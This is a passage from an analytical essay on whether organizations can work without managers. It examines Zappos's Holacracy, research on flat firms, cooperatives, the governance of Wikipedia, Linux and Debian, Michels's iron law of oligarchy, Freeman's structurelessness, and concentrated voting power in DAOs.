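Within a few years Zappos had given up much of Holacracy. Quartz later reported that it had dropped the rigid meetings and brought managers back. An executive who had helped introduce the system spoke of "big challenges" in the business figures, and the company wanted employees to think about customers again. It kept the circles, about 460 of them with 4,700 roles.

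By March 2017, the company had begun to replace the written rules with prices. Circles ran like small businesses, with their own profit-and-loss statements, and sold services to each other at market rates. Previously, a team pitched to a finance committee for an annual budget and had little reason to save money once it got one. Now it had to earn its budget from other circles or from customers, and even research teams had to find a sponsor.

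The economic theory predicts this kind of move in a firm that grows large without managers. Lee and Edmondson expected a system of precise written roles, like Holacracy, to handle growth better than Valve's informal one. Zappos's experience counts against this, but so much changed there at once that we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the roles.

Hsieh left Zappos in 2020. Corporate Rebels, a company that promotes self-management, later concluded with regret that Zappos seemed to have gone back to Amazon's traditional management after large layoffs.

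Reingold reported in 2016 that about 300 companies used Holacracy and that Zappos was easily the largest. Some other users gave it up sooner than Zappos did. Hsieh's property venture in Las Vegas dropped it in 2014, the publishing site Medium abandoned it in 2016, and the consulting firm Undercurrent had also tried it without success. Nonprofit Quarterly collected complaints from charities and campaigning groups, which found the system mechanical and dehumanizing and said that running it took time away from their work.

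### Evidence from thousands of firms

Case studies can't show what would have happened to the same company with managers. Saerom Lee, of the Wharton School, studied a much larger sample, made up of video game start-ups. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) argues that a flat structure helps creative success, meaning novelty, but harms commercial success, meaning profit. New ideas meet fewer obstacles when there are few layers of management, but employees can also drift between ideas, start projects that are beyond them, and fight over what to do next.

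The sample covered studios responsible for more than 190,000 games, according to Fast Company Middle East, and each additional layer of management was associated with customer ratings about 1 percent lower, a small creative loss. Lee also found that more layers went with greater commercial success. In an interview that Low (2022) reposted, Lee said that most successful businesses that start flat begin adding levels of management at 20 or 30 employees. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that founders need to plan a hierarchy much earlier than they expect.

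Lee's figure of twenty or thirty people is compatible with Valve having run for years with ten times as many, because Lee counted management layers and didn't ask what had replaced them. A start-up with one founder and 25 developers counts as flat whether it has an elaborate procedure for settling disputes or none, and most start-ups probably have none. The study is good evidence against simply neglecting to appoint managers, but much weaker evidence about companies that have written down another way of doing managers' work.

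Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this data. Management layers may help a studio sell games, but strong sales also let a studio afford more managers. A studio that hopes for a big commercial hit may both hire managers early and choose a safer game. The safer game would then lower its ratings and raise its sales, even if the managers had no effect on either.

Marchetti and Puranam (2025), in *Are less hierarchical firms organized around stronger cultures?*, studied a possible substitute for managers, a strong culture, meaning a set of beliefs that nearly everyone in the company shares. They used 1.5 million Glassdoor employee reviews to measure the strength of culture in 23,000 US firms by how far each firm's reviews converged on a few themes. They used 42 million professional profiles to estimate each firm's hierarchy as the share of its employees who were managers. Firms with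 stronger cultures had proportionally fewer managers.

That could be because employees who share a culture need less direction from managers. If every employee of a hotel believes that a guest's comfort comes before cost, nobody needs to ask permission to replace a broken kettle. Or it could be because managers split a culture up, as each builds a department with its own habits. Marchetti and Puranam ran several tests, all correlational, that supported the idea that culture and managers are substitutes.

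In *Big Data Confirms It*, Minnaar (2025) of Corporate Rebels wrote that Marchetti and Puranam's paper had used big data to prove what people in self-management had felt for years. The paper supports a narrower claim. A company where one employee in twenty is a manager has fewer bosses than a company with one in eight, but it still has bosses, and the finding is about which firms have strong cultures, not which ones do well. The paper also implies that removing layers gets harder as a company grows. Marchetti and Puranam recommend that companies doing so select and socialize workers carefully, and a company that hires thousands of people a year will find it harder to be selective. Zappos took selection further than most companies and offered recruits several thousand dollars to quit during training.

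Self-management doesn't suit everyone. *Does a self-managed organization leave employees behind?* (Butsch and Bell, 2025) reviews research which found that these companies favour extraverted people who are open to new experience over people prone to worry and self-doubt, and that high performers benefit while low performers struggle. At Zappos, though, Reingold met some introverts who liked the new meetings because everyone got a turn to speak. If self-managing firms mostly attract and keep capable, confident people, comparing their results with those of ordinary firms will make the structure look better than it is.

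### Do managers still matter?

Nicolai Foss of Copenhagen Business School and Peter Klein of Baylor University made the fullest case against the bossless company in their 2022 book *Why Managers Matter*. One of their objections, according to the *Book Review* in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, is that popular writers pick examples of bad hierarchy and conclude that hierarchy is bad in general. In *‘Why Managers Matter’ as Applied Organization (Design) Theory*, they criticize this literature for "bad empiricism and half-baked organization theory".

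According to Mazzelli (2022), in *Why managers matter*, their theoretical claim is that a group can't divide its labour and fit the results together without some form of hierarchy. *Can bossless management work?*, in strategy+business, quotes a passage in which they write that the right structure depends on factors such as technology, competition and uncertainty, and agree that the manager's role needs to be redefined. They think Valve can do without managers partly because its activities have few interdependencies. Some critics reply that making a modern video game involves a lot of interdependent work. Both are right, because the work is interdependent within each project but hardly at all between projects.

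Foss had earlier studied Oticon, a Danish hearing aid maker that in the 1990s let employees join any project they liked and later retreated from the experiment. Foss explained the retreat by a problem Williamson had identified: an owner who can intervene can't credibly promise not to. Oticon's management kept the right to halt projects and used it, and employees learned that their freedom could end at any moment. The case is awkward for both sides, since Oticon's bossless experiment failed because of the authority that management kept.

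Researchers who study self-management accept more of this than the fierce titles suggest. Lee and Edmondson agree that someone still has to do the work of managing, but they don't think it must belong to one person with general power over another. They also suspect that hierarchy persists partly because people believe in it and can't picture an alternative, so the fact that it is common is poor evidence that it works best. Michael Lee has since studied how people behave in a decentralized organization, and Schoenberger reports that success depended on small habits that let employees "work from roles" instead of rank.

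Much of the dispute is about what counts as hierarchy. If nested circles and elected pay committees count as "some form of hierarchy", then nearly every self-managing firm supports Foss and Klein. A stricter question is whether people can coordinate closely linked work when no one has a general right to overrule the others. Lee and Edmondson concede that researchers know very little about this. Most studies of coordination without orders took place in companies where a manager could still step in to settle a dispute.

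Emergencies would be a good test of whether organizations can run without managers. Michael Lee's next project concerns a decentralized organization that imposed a more hierarchical structure to survive the COVID-19 pandemic, which left some of its workers feeling betrayed. The change fits the theory that urgent work needs a commander, but the workers' reaction shows that a temporary commander can do lasting damage to trust.

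Foss and Klein concede one good point to their opponents, that organization theory has paid too little attention to how control affects motivation. As Puranam writes in *Deflating the Rhetoric Around “Flat Firms”*, researchers know a good deal about how to flatten a hierarchy but much less about when it is worth doing. It may sometimes be worth doing simply because employees prefer it, even if the company makes no more money.

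### Who tells the success stories

Most of the famous examples are companies that were doing well when someone wrote about them. If a hundred firms gave up their managers and ten flourished, a book about those ten would read the same as if all hundred had. Some failures are known, such as Medium's, but usually because the company was already well known. A small firm that gave up managers and went bankrupt a year later is unlikely to appear in a case study. Lee's sample of game studios is valuable partly because the studios weren't chosen for their success.

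The people who describe these companies often sell the method too. Robertson, who invented Holacracy, offers companies the software to run it. Asked whether the system works, he told Reingold, "Where I don't measure success is by looking at the actual end results". He also said that it takes five to ten years to settle in, so almost no failure by then could have counted against it. A consultant, Frederic Laloux, wrote *Reinventing Organizations*, the book that inspired Hsieh's 2015 memo. Zappos had a unit that advised other companies on its culture, and Morning Star set up an institute to spread self-management.

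Academic work on these companies isn't wholly independent of them. Michael Lee was a co-author of *Beyond the Holacracy Hype*, a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, with John Bunch, who led the introduction of Holacracy at Zappos. The article didn't simply promote the system. According to Workable's *Holacracy after the hype*, it concluded that Holacracy's value depends on how a company needs to balance reliability against adaptability. But researchers can study such companies closely only if the companies let them in, and a company in trouble has less reason to do so.

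The role of founders also makes these cases harder to interpret. Hsieh, Rufer and Valve's Gabe Newell each had the power to choose the system and to protect it from investors and impatient executives. Hsieh used his authority as chief executive to abolish Zappos's managers by memo. A company whose founder strongly believes in self-management may do well because of the founder's other talents, and self-management may not last after the founder leaves.

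### Are the large companies made of small ones?

People often cite three companies as proof that self-management can work at a large scale. W. L. Gore, the maker of Gore-Tex fabric, has more than 10,000 employees. Its founder, Bill Gore, tried to keep each plant to around 200 people so that they could all know each other, and the company built new plants instead of letting the old ones grow. Newcomers have a sponsor who helps them find their place, and colleagues rank each other's contributions when the company sets pay. People become leaders largely by attracting followers, though Gore also has a chief executive.

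Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing organization, started with a single team in 2006 and employed about 10,000 nurses roughly a decade later. The nurses work in neighbourhood teams of up to twelve that do their own hiring and scheduling. Coaches advise struggling teams but can't give them orders, and a small head office does the billing. The Chinese appliance maker Haier, which is several times larger, removed thousands of middle managers and divided itself into some 4,000 "microenterprises" that buy and sell services among themselves, much as the circles at Zappos later did. Each microenterprise has a leader who answers for its results, so Haier resembles a market of tiny firms more than a company without bosses.

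Corporate Rebels' *Is Organization Structure More Important Than Company Culture?* describes both Buurtzorg and Haier as networks of teams, and praises them for letting each team have its own culture. This is in tension with Marchetti and Puranam's finding about beliefs shared across a whole firm. Both can be right if the teams have little to do with each other. Buurtzorg's nurses in Utrecht and Groningen, for example, don't need to think alike, because neither group's patients depend on the other group.

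The largest example that Lee and Edmondson discuss is Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives from the Basque Country with more than 70,000 workers, who also own it. Its cooperatives make industrial goods, sell insurance and run shops, and they can mostly operate separately. When they need a common decision, they rely on elections. Mondragon has the levels of an ordinary corporation, but the people at each level choose who represents them at the next. Workers choose representatives for their cooperative, the cooperatives send representatives to a cluster, and the clusters send representatives to the corporation, where a long process combines their views into a strategy. Leaders rotate so that none becomes permanent.

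So the large successes consist mostly of small units. Zappos, the best-documented attempt to run a company of closely linked departments without managers, moved towards small units too. None of these companies has shown that thousands of people can do tightly connected work as equals. But conventional corporations also divide into plants and branches as they grow, for the same reason. At Buurtzorg and Haier, the center still handled matters that no unit could settle for itself, such as Buurtzorg's billing and the decision to break up Haier.

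## How do Wikipedia, Linux and Debian coordinate thousands of people?

The large companies without managers consist mostly of small units that have little to do with each other. By contrast, Wikipedia, the Linux kernel and Debian each have thousands of people working on one shared product, though hardly anyone can tell anyone else what to work on. English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and manages a computer's memory and devices. Debian is a complete operating system that volunteers assemble from the kernel and thousands of other programs.

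### One disputed edit on Wikipedia

Suppose Ana, a Wikipedia editor, adds a sentence to an article about a dam, saying that poor maintenance caused a flood. Readers see it at once. Another editor, Ben, thinks her source is unreliable and reverts the edit, which takes a click or two because the software keeps every earlier version. Ana could restore her sentence just as easily, and neither editor outranks the other.

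Wikipedia's dispute resolution page sets out the next steps. Ana and Ben are supposed to try to settle the disagreement on the article's public talk page, and almost every later step requires proof that they tried. If that fails, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, post on a noticeboard about reliable sources, or ask a volunteer to help them find a compromise. None of these helpers can impose an answer.

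To bring in more people, Ben opens a request for comment on the talk page, and a bot alerts editors who have signed up for such notices. When the discussion ends, an uninvolved editor may read the arguments and declare what consensus they support. This is the first step where one person's judgement counts for more than the others'. According to Wikipedia's administrators page, administrators normally judge the outcome of certain discussions, such as whether to delete an article, though other editors may close some of them.

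If Ana accepts the result, the dispute can end without anyone using special powers. If she keeps restoring her sentence, the dispute becomes one about her conduct. Ben can then report her to the administrators, experienced editors who can block accounts, delete pages and lock an article against changes. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors who can ban someone from the site. But the committee will not rule on what caused the flood. Administrators and arbitrators have authority over people's behaviour, while the editors still taking part decide the article's wording.

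That limit is weaker than it looks, because removing people from an argument can change the outcome. In January 2025 the committee barred eight editors from articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It based the bans on their behaviour, but the articles may well read differently without eight of the keenest participants.

Editors can also ban someone, even a founder, by consensus and without the committee. In June 2026 they banned Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's two founders. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors accused him of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X to support a project he had proposed on the site. The editor who closed the discussion found a clear consensus for a ban. After a dispute over procedure, a second administrator reinstated the ban ten hours later, once the discussion had run for the required time. Sanger called the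 administrators "an anonymous mob with practically unlimited power".

### A patch's route into Linux

A developer who fixes a fault in a Linux wifi driver sends the fix to a public mailing list as a *patch*, a file that lists the lines to change. Other developers criticize it and she revises it. *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a patch then reaches the official kernel. The kernel consists of subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and most of them have a maintainer who keeps a separate copy of the code, called a tree. If the wireless maintainer accepts the patch, it goes into the wireless tree. The networking maintainer pulls that tree into a larger one. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and is the only person who can add code to the official version, then pulls the larger tree into it.

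Torvalds can't read every change to Linux. A typical release contains about 13,000 changes, and at ten minutes each, reading them would take him nearly 2,170 hours, or about three months working day and night. He picks very few himself (112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one release) and otherwise trusts the maintainers below him, who trust those below them. The documentation calls this a "chain of trust", and it rarely has more than two or three links.

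Two patches that work separately can fail when combined, for example if one changes a core function and the other still calls it the old way. One maintainer therefore combines the subsystem trees into a test version, *linux-next*, to find such conflicts early. Torvalds then accepts new features for about two weeks. For the next six to ten weeks he accepts only fixes and releases a new test version about every week. He is quite likely to remove a patch that breaks something that used to work.

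This structure is a hierarchy in the strict sense, since Torvalds can overrule a maintainer and a maintainer can overrule a developer. It is unusual, though, because maintainers can refuse work but can't assign it. Developers or their employers decide what they work on. Companies often hire well-known kernel developers, and a chip maker can order its staff to write a driver, so some of the labour on Linux is directed by ordinary bosses outside the project.

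The maintainers' veto can delay good patches, because most maintainers have day jobs and the right one may be busy. As a partial remedy, the developer Andrew Morton runs a tree that takes in patches with no obvious route into the kernel. In a typical cycle, 5 to 10 percent of all changes arrive through it.

### How Debian's developers overrule their officers

Debian divides its operating system into packages, each containing a program or a component that other programs need. The developer who maintains a package decides how to build it and when to update it. Nobody can order a developer to do any work.

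Debian has officers for matters that affect the whole project. Every year the developers elect a leader, who represents the project and appoints delegates to handle ongoing jobs. Delegates can refuse to admit new developers and can expel existing ones, according to an earlier version of Debian's constitution. A Technical Committee settles technical disputes and can overrule a package's maintainer.

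The developers as a body have authority over all of these people. Under Debian's constitution, they can pass a general resolution that recalls the leader or reverses any officer's decision. Suppose a delegate expels someone and others think it unjust. A developer can propose a resolution to reverse the decision, which goes forward if five colleagues sponsor it, the number required for a project of Debian's size. Twice as many sponsors can put the decision on hold, which matters if it would do damage before a vote could take place. The developers then rank the options on the ballot, including the option of doing nothing.

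The majority required depends on what the resolution would change. If 347 people vote and all express a preference, 174 are enough to overrule the leader or a delegate. Overruling the Technical Committee takes two votes in favour for each one against, or 232, and changing the constitution takes three to one, or 261. To prevent a handful of people from deciding for everybody, the winning option also needs support from at least one and a half times the square root of the number of developers. That was about 28 people when Debian had 347 developers and is about 48 now. Because this threshold grows more slowly than the membership, decisions remain possible as the project grows, but a shrinking fraction of the members can bind the rest.

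In Debian's latest leadership election, 347 of its 1,039 developers voted, or about a third (Giraud, 2026, *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*). Sruthi Chandran won with 289 votes, against 50 for "None of the above" (Linuxiac, 2026, *Debian Names a New Leader for the Project*).

Turnout used to be higher. In figures published by Debian (2026), 208 of 347 developers voted in 1999, or 60 percent. When Steve McIntyre won in 2008, about 49 percent of 1,075 voted, according to Linux Magazine's *Steve McIntyre is the New Debian Project Leader*. Part of the latest drop may be because Debian (2026) listed Chandran as the only candidate, and few people vote when there is only one candidate. Membership is better evidence than turnout of how well the system scales. Debian tripled in size in its early years under this constitution and then stopped growing, so it is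 evidence that the system works for about a thousand developers, but it provides no evidence about ten thousand.

### Why so many people can work at once

Most pairs of kernel developers never need to talk to each other. A developer sees what is missing or broken in the current code and changes it, and the next person responds to the changed code. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a word coined for termites, which build on what other termites have already built. It depends on everyone being able to see the latest version of the work and who changed what. Wikipedia's page histories show this, and so does Git, the version-control program used by most kernel developers and by teams of AI agents that share code.

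People still discuss the work. The kernel's main mailing list can carry 500 messages a day, and the documentation advises newcomers not to try to follow every discussion, because nobody else does. Contributors can ignore most of these messages because the work is modular. Someone who maintains a wifi driver can skip the arguments about video, and Ana and Ben can argue about their dam for a year without delaying edits to the article on owls.

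Easy reversal matters even more, because it determines how many strangers a project can let in. A vandal may need a minute to ruin a Wikipedia article, and a reader can restore it in a few seconds. As long as repair takes less effort than damage, Wikipedia can publish first and check afterwards. The kernel's developers can also revert a patch easily, but only until release. After that, faulty code is running on machines they don't control, which is a good reason to check first and to let only one person make the final merge.

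Even on Wikipedia, reverting a bad edit doesn't always undo the harm. During the 2026 World Cup, after a match with two controversial decisions, the article on the referee falsely identified him as Jewish for up to eight hours, according to newspaper reports that Bri and Smallbones summarized in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. An editor could delete the claim in seconds, but people who had read it would still remember it and have their screenshots.

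Volunteers also pick their own tasks, so nobody has to assign the work or pay for it. People tend to choose what they know and enjoy, and those who lose interest leave without disrupting much. But dull or unpleasant jobs may go undone.

Finally, people who lose an argument can take a copy of the work and leave. The Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* explains that all code in the kernel must carry a license compatible with the GPL, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it. Wikipedia's text and Debian's software carry similar permissions. In 2014 Debian's Technical Committee split evenly over whether to adopt systemd, a program that starts up the rest of the system, as the default. The chair used a casting vote to decide in favor of systemd, and some of those who objected copied Debian and founded a rival, Devuan.

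A leader who knows that contributors can copy the project and leave has a reason to listen to them. But a copy of Wikipedia would start with seven million articles and no editors, no readers and no right to the name. The threat to leave is most credible when many of the people who do the work would leave together, and a single unhappy editor can't make that threat.

### Which of the three holds together best?

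The kernel has the steepest hierarchy and has to be the most coherent, since its parts run as one program and an error in memory management can crash everything else. Wikipedia is at the other extreme, because two of its articles can give different dates for the same battle and both remain readable. Debian falls in between, with separate packages that have to work on the same machine. This pattern fits Williamson's theory, which predicts more authority where the parts depend on each other more. Three projects can't prove the theory, though, and the founders' choices could explain the pattern instead, since Torvalds kept the final decision for himself while Wikipedia's other founder, Jimmy Wales, gave up much of his authority.

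Wikipedia struggles when thousands of editors have to agree on a single answer, as they do for site-wide rules. Lodewijk, a Dutch editor who researches deliberative democracy, complained in a 2026 essay in *The Signpost* that the larger Wikipedias wrote many of their policies in the early 2000s and have hardly managed to rewrite them since, though they can still add rules for new problems. He blames the request for comment, in which people propose ideas, edit the wording, argue and vote all at once. A discussion on English Wikipedia counts as large if 150 people join in, and one experienced editor may have to work out what consensus 200 comments support. Small Wikipedias, whose members can all meet in one room or one call, change their rules more easily.

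Lodewijk relies on his own experience and that of his friends, and the old rules may have lasted because they are good. He doubts that, and there is a structural reason to agree with him. Editors can improve an article through a thousand separate edits because each editor needs to persuade only the few people who care about that page, whereas a site-wide policy has to satisfy everyone who joins the discussion.

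### Who ended up with special powers

English Wikipedia had 810 administrators in June 2026, about one for every 340 editors, according to Wikipedia's own statistics. Most editors make five or fewer changes a month. Among the roughly 30,000 who make more, about one in 40 is an administrator. The count for Linux dates from about 2020.

| Project | Contributors | People with special powers | How members can remove them |
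|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 276,077 editors | 810 administrators; 15 seats on the Arbitration Committee | Recall petition and new vote for administrators; regular elections for arbitrators |
| Linux kernel | About 2,000 developers in a year | Torvalds and the subsystem maintainers | No vote; developers can only persuade them or copy the code |
| Debian | 1,039 developers | One leader, the leader's delegates, the Technical Committee | General resolution to recall the leader or overrule any of them |

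Removing a Wikipedia administrator is now fairly easy on paper. Under the rules on Wikipedia's administrator recall page, 25 experienced editors can force a new vote on an administrator by signing a petition within 30 days. An administrator who gets 60 percent keeps the job, and between 50 and 60 percent a small group of senior editors called bureaucrats decides. New candidates generally need about 75 percent to be sure of success, so an administrator can stay with a level of support that would have been too low to get the job originally. That seems sensible, because someone who has spent years blocking people has probably made enemies. Petitioners must wait at least a year after an administrator's last successful vote.

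Wikipedia's arbitrators were originally deputies of its founder, Jimmy Wales. Until the start of 2004, Wales handled every serious dispute himself and was the only person who could ban users, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/History*. When he handed this work to a committee, he kept the right "to dissolve the whole thing if it turns out to be a disaster". Editors now elect the members, who need 60 percent support for a two-year term and 50 percent for a one-year term, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee Election/Rules*. Arbitrators are very rarely dismissed mid-term. When one was removed in 2023, editors could not recall an earlier removal for misconduct, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023), although others had resigned amid controversy.

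None of these votes binds the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that owns Wikipedia's servers and employs its programmers. The Signpost (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six users of the Serbian Wikipedia, including administrators, from all its sites. In May the Foundation announced that it would disband the team that built tools at editors' request. *Community Tech development team disbanded* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people signed a petition in solidarity with the staff, one of the largest in English Wikipedia's history. The Foundation's technology chief replied that she was "in listening mode".

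Editors vote on some members of the Foundation's board, but the board controls who can run. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) describes how the board removed two candidates from the ballot in October 2025. Wikipedia's editors therefore cannot dismiss the site's owner, much as the staff of Valve or Morning Star cannot dismiss the owners of their companies.

### Why a hospital can't run like a wiki

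Wikipedia can let anyone edit and check the work afterwards because editors can revert mistakes. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney can't undo it, so a hospital has to check people's competence beforehand and settle who decides in the operating theatre. Power grid operators have even less room for error. They must keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, and if one line fails, the current shifts to others, which may overload and fail in turn before anyone has had time to discuss it.

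The other conditions are often missing too. A hospital can't make all its work public, because patients' records are confidential. It also can't rely on nurses to volunteer for night shifts. And employees who think a firm is badly run can't copy its factory and leave with the copy. They can resign, but the machines, cash and customer contracts stay behind, so their departure threatens the owner less than the Linux maintainers' departure would threaten Torvalds.

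Some work in firms and hospitals does meet the conditions. A hospital could let any nurse rewrite a draft guideline on dressing wounds and keep every earlier version, because a bad sentence in a draft harms nobody. A grid company could do the same with the code of a simulator. Mistakes can do harm once someone applies the guideline to a patient or connects the code to a live switch. Faults in Linux also do more damage after release, and one person controls what is released.

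## Does hierarchy return under another name?

Every bossless company and open project covered so far ended up with some members who have more power than others, such as Wikipedia's administrators and the circle leads at Zappos. According to two classic arguments, this was inevitable. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a few leaders come to control any large organization, even when the members elect them. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman (1972) argued that a group that refuses to have leaders gets them anyway and has no way to dismiss them.

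### Why elected leaders might take over

Michels knew his main example from the inside. He was an active member of the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party with a million members, from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Workers are weak on their own, so they have to organize.
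2. Thousands of members can't meet to debate every question, so they choose delegates to act for them.
3. The delegates' work becomes specialized. It takes public speaking and a knowledge of law, finance and parliamentary procedure, which members with other jobs have little chance to learn.
4. Members can then no longer check the leaders' work properly, and couldn't replace them at short notice.
5. Leaders who are that hard to replace can defy the members, and they use their grip on meetings, nominations and party newspapers to stay in office.

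One of Michels's examples was the school for officials that the German party opened in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or found a job in it straight after the course, and only 40 went back to manual work. Another example came from Italy, where 24 of the 27 socialist members of parliament resigned in 1906 after clashing with the rank and file over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, which Michels took as proof that offering to resign strengthens a leader.

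The Italian case is weaker than he thought. By his own estimate, a party's members were at most about a tenth of its voters, so most of the people who elected the deputies had not quarrelled with them. He also generalized from a case he considered extreme, as he believed that Germans were unusually willing to take orders and that their socialist party had the most entrenched leadership of any. Still, Jacobin, though critical of him, grants that professional officials tend to dominate large parties.

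### Why leaderless groups might have hidden leaders

Freeman was writing about the American women's liberation movement, where many groups had no officers or formal rules as a matter of principle. Her argument starts from friendship instead of expertise:

1. People who meet regularly always develop some structure, because they differ in talent, temperament and background.
2. Some of them are friends, who also discuss the group's business between meetings.
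3. If the group has no official channels of communication, the friends' conversations are the only channel, and the friends often agree on a decision before anyone else has heard of it.
4. The group never gave the friends this power, so it has no procedure for taking it away.

An inner circle can exclude people without anyone planning it. Newcomers join because they fit in and have time to socialize, so a competent woman with a full-time job may never get a say. Valve's informal groups could exclude people in the same way.

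Freeman wanted groups to give specific tasks to named people by a democratic procedure, make those people answer to the group, and spread information widely. She expected rules to give outsiders a way to challenge the circles of friends, but not to abolish those circles. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that Freeman had distorted and maligned the leaderless group. Neither of them offered quantitative evidence, and Freeman's essay is best read as a careful first-hand account of how hidden influence works.

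Freeman's first remedy is delegation, which is where Michels thought the trouble began. They also explain the failure differently. Michels's party members have the right to dismiss their leaders but can't bring themselves to use it, while the members of Freeman's groups have no such right.

### Unequal influence and leaders nobody can remove

It is easy to show that influence becomes unequal as groups develop, because some people know more, work longer hours or speak better than others. This may do no harm as long as the other members can overrule them. The claim that members can no longer remove their leaders is much stronger. If true, it means the group has an informal hierarchy that nobody chose.

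Michels called professional leaders "stable and irremovable", but elsewhere he conceded that a democratic party needs powerful leaders yet is "at least able to change these". He also observed that established leaders often give way to members' opinions because they fear that a rival will take up the cause. Members who can play one leader off against another have a good deal of control, even if they never govern directly.

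A better test of which claim is right is whether leaders keep their power after they stop doing the job. Counting dismissals won't settle the question. If leaders seldom lose office, members may be unable to remove them or may be satisfied with them.

### What happens as wikis grow

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested the iron law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, like Wikipedia. These were nearly all of the largest 1 percent of wikis hosted by the company Wikia, and many covered video games or television shows. The typical wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. Shaw and Hill examined the complete record of edits from 2004 to April 2010, week by week, to see what changed as the number of contributors rose.

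All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. A wiki with 2.7 times as many contributors had 19 percent lower odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week. As wikis grew, existing administrators did more of the editing on rules and policy pages. They also reverted more edits by experienced contributors, which Shaw and Hill took as a sign that the leaders' interests were diverging from everyone else's.

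The second and third effects were tiny. By Shaw and Hill's coefficients, doubling the number of contributors was associated with about 2 percent more policy edits by administrators and 3 percent more reverts. They report far larger effects in their text, but these don't match the coefficients. They acknowledge that one extra revert every few weeks might not feel like much of a shift towards oligarchy.

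Their measure of growth is also questionable. They counted everyone who had ever edited a wiki, including people who had left, and controlled for the number of editors active each week. They were therefore partly comparing wikis that had the same number of active editors but different numbers of former ones, and having more former editors doesn't mean a wiki needs more administrators.

One wiki in the sample, about the city of Seattle, appointed no administrators between late 2005 and 2010, although new contributors kept arriving. A clique may have kept others out, or perhaps nobody else wanted the job. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measured how people gained power but not whether they could lose it.

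### Voting without a meeting hall

Michels doubted that better communications would make direct democracy workable, since ten thousand people still couldn't assemble for every decision. Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, have removed that obstacle by letting members vote online. Members vote with tokens, usually with one vote per token, and in most DAOs anybody can buy more. The votes decide how to spend the organization's money and how to change its software, which often provides a lending or trading service. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public record, can carry out the result automatically.

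Most DAO members still don't vote. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. These were the proposals that had drawn the most votes in each DAO, yet average turnout was only 6.3 percent. On an average proposal, the top tenth of voters cast 76.2 percent of the votes, and the largest voter cast 37.5 percent.

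Cong and colleagues compare this with public companies, where the largest shareholder has an average of 26 percent of the votes. But the company figure is a share of all existing votes, while the DAO figure is a share of votes cast. At a turnout of 6.3 percent, someone who casts 37.5 percent of the votes holds only about 2.4 percent of all existing votes. Such a voter is powerful mainly because other people don't vote, and those people could in principle outvote them next time.

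Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that the top ten holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of them. In the 36 DAOs that require voters to register, an average of only 21 percent of eligible tokens were registered. One reason is that many owners keep their tokens with exchanges or lending services, where they can't use them to vote.

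Some of the concentration comes from a rule meant to protect members. An attacker can buy or borrow enough tokens to win a vote to empty the treasury, then leave. Somebody did this in 2022 to a DAO called Beanstalk and took about $181 million. To prevent such attacks, some DAOs give votes only to people who lock their tokens away for a time. At Curve, a trading service, members who lock their tokens for four years get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Few people want to wait that long, so many hand their tokens to a company called Convex, which locks them and issues tradable substitutes. Convex passes most of the profit on to these members but keeps the votes.

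According to Pahari and colleagues, none of the DAOs that lock tokens has suffered a takeover of this kind, but Convex now has 53 percent of the votes at Curve. A member who dislikes how Convex votes can't get the original tokens back. They can only sell the substitutes, often at a large discount, and the votes stay with Convex. This is the closest the DAO evidence comes to a leader whom members can't remove.

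Ordinary delegation is easy to reverse, yet people rarely reverse it. Token holders on Cardano, a blockchain that also makes decisions by vote, can assign their votes to a representative and switch to another at any time without a fee. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that 94 percent of 220,784 delegators never switched over eleven months, even when their representative had become inactive. Ten representatives held 48.7 percent of the active voting power. Satisfaction can't explain why people left their votes with someone who had stopped using them. Eleven months is a short time, but this is good evidence for Michels's view that members neglect their rights.

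Voting power doesn't always keep concentrating. Cong and colleagues found that, on average, it became more concentrated over a DAO's first 30 proposals. But *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that concentration gradually fell at Uniswap, a large trading service, although the largest voter still cast an average of 46 percent of the votes. Curialab's *Quantifying Decentralization* found that concentration at Arbitrum rose and then levelled off, with ten addresses holding almost half the voting power.

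DAOs are also a poor test of whether equals become unequal, because their members don't start as equals. One investment firm estimates that founding teams and early investors receive nearly half of the tokens that DAOs distribute to voters. DAOs may have a counterpart to Freeman's circles of friends. Complexity Science Hub's *Who Really Calls the Shots in Crypto Decision-Making?* describes "inner circles" of contributors at the center of the networks of people who vote alike.

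### How groups have kept leaders removable

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied accounts of small societies without strong chiefs, many of them bands of hunter-gatherers. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that their members were as ambitious as anyone else but joined forces against anybody who tried to dominate. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". People begin with gossip and ridicule, then ignore orders, and may finally desert, expel or kill a persistent bully. The !Kung of the Kalahari disparage the meat a successful hunter brings home so that he won't grow arrogant.

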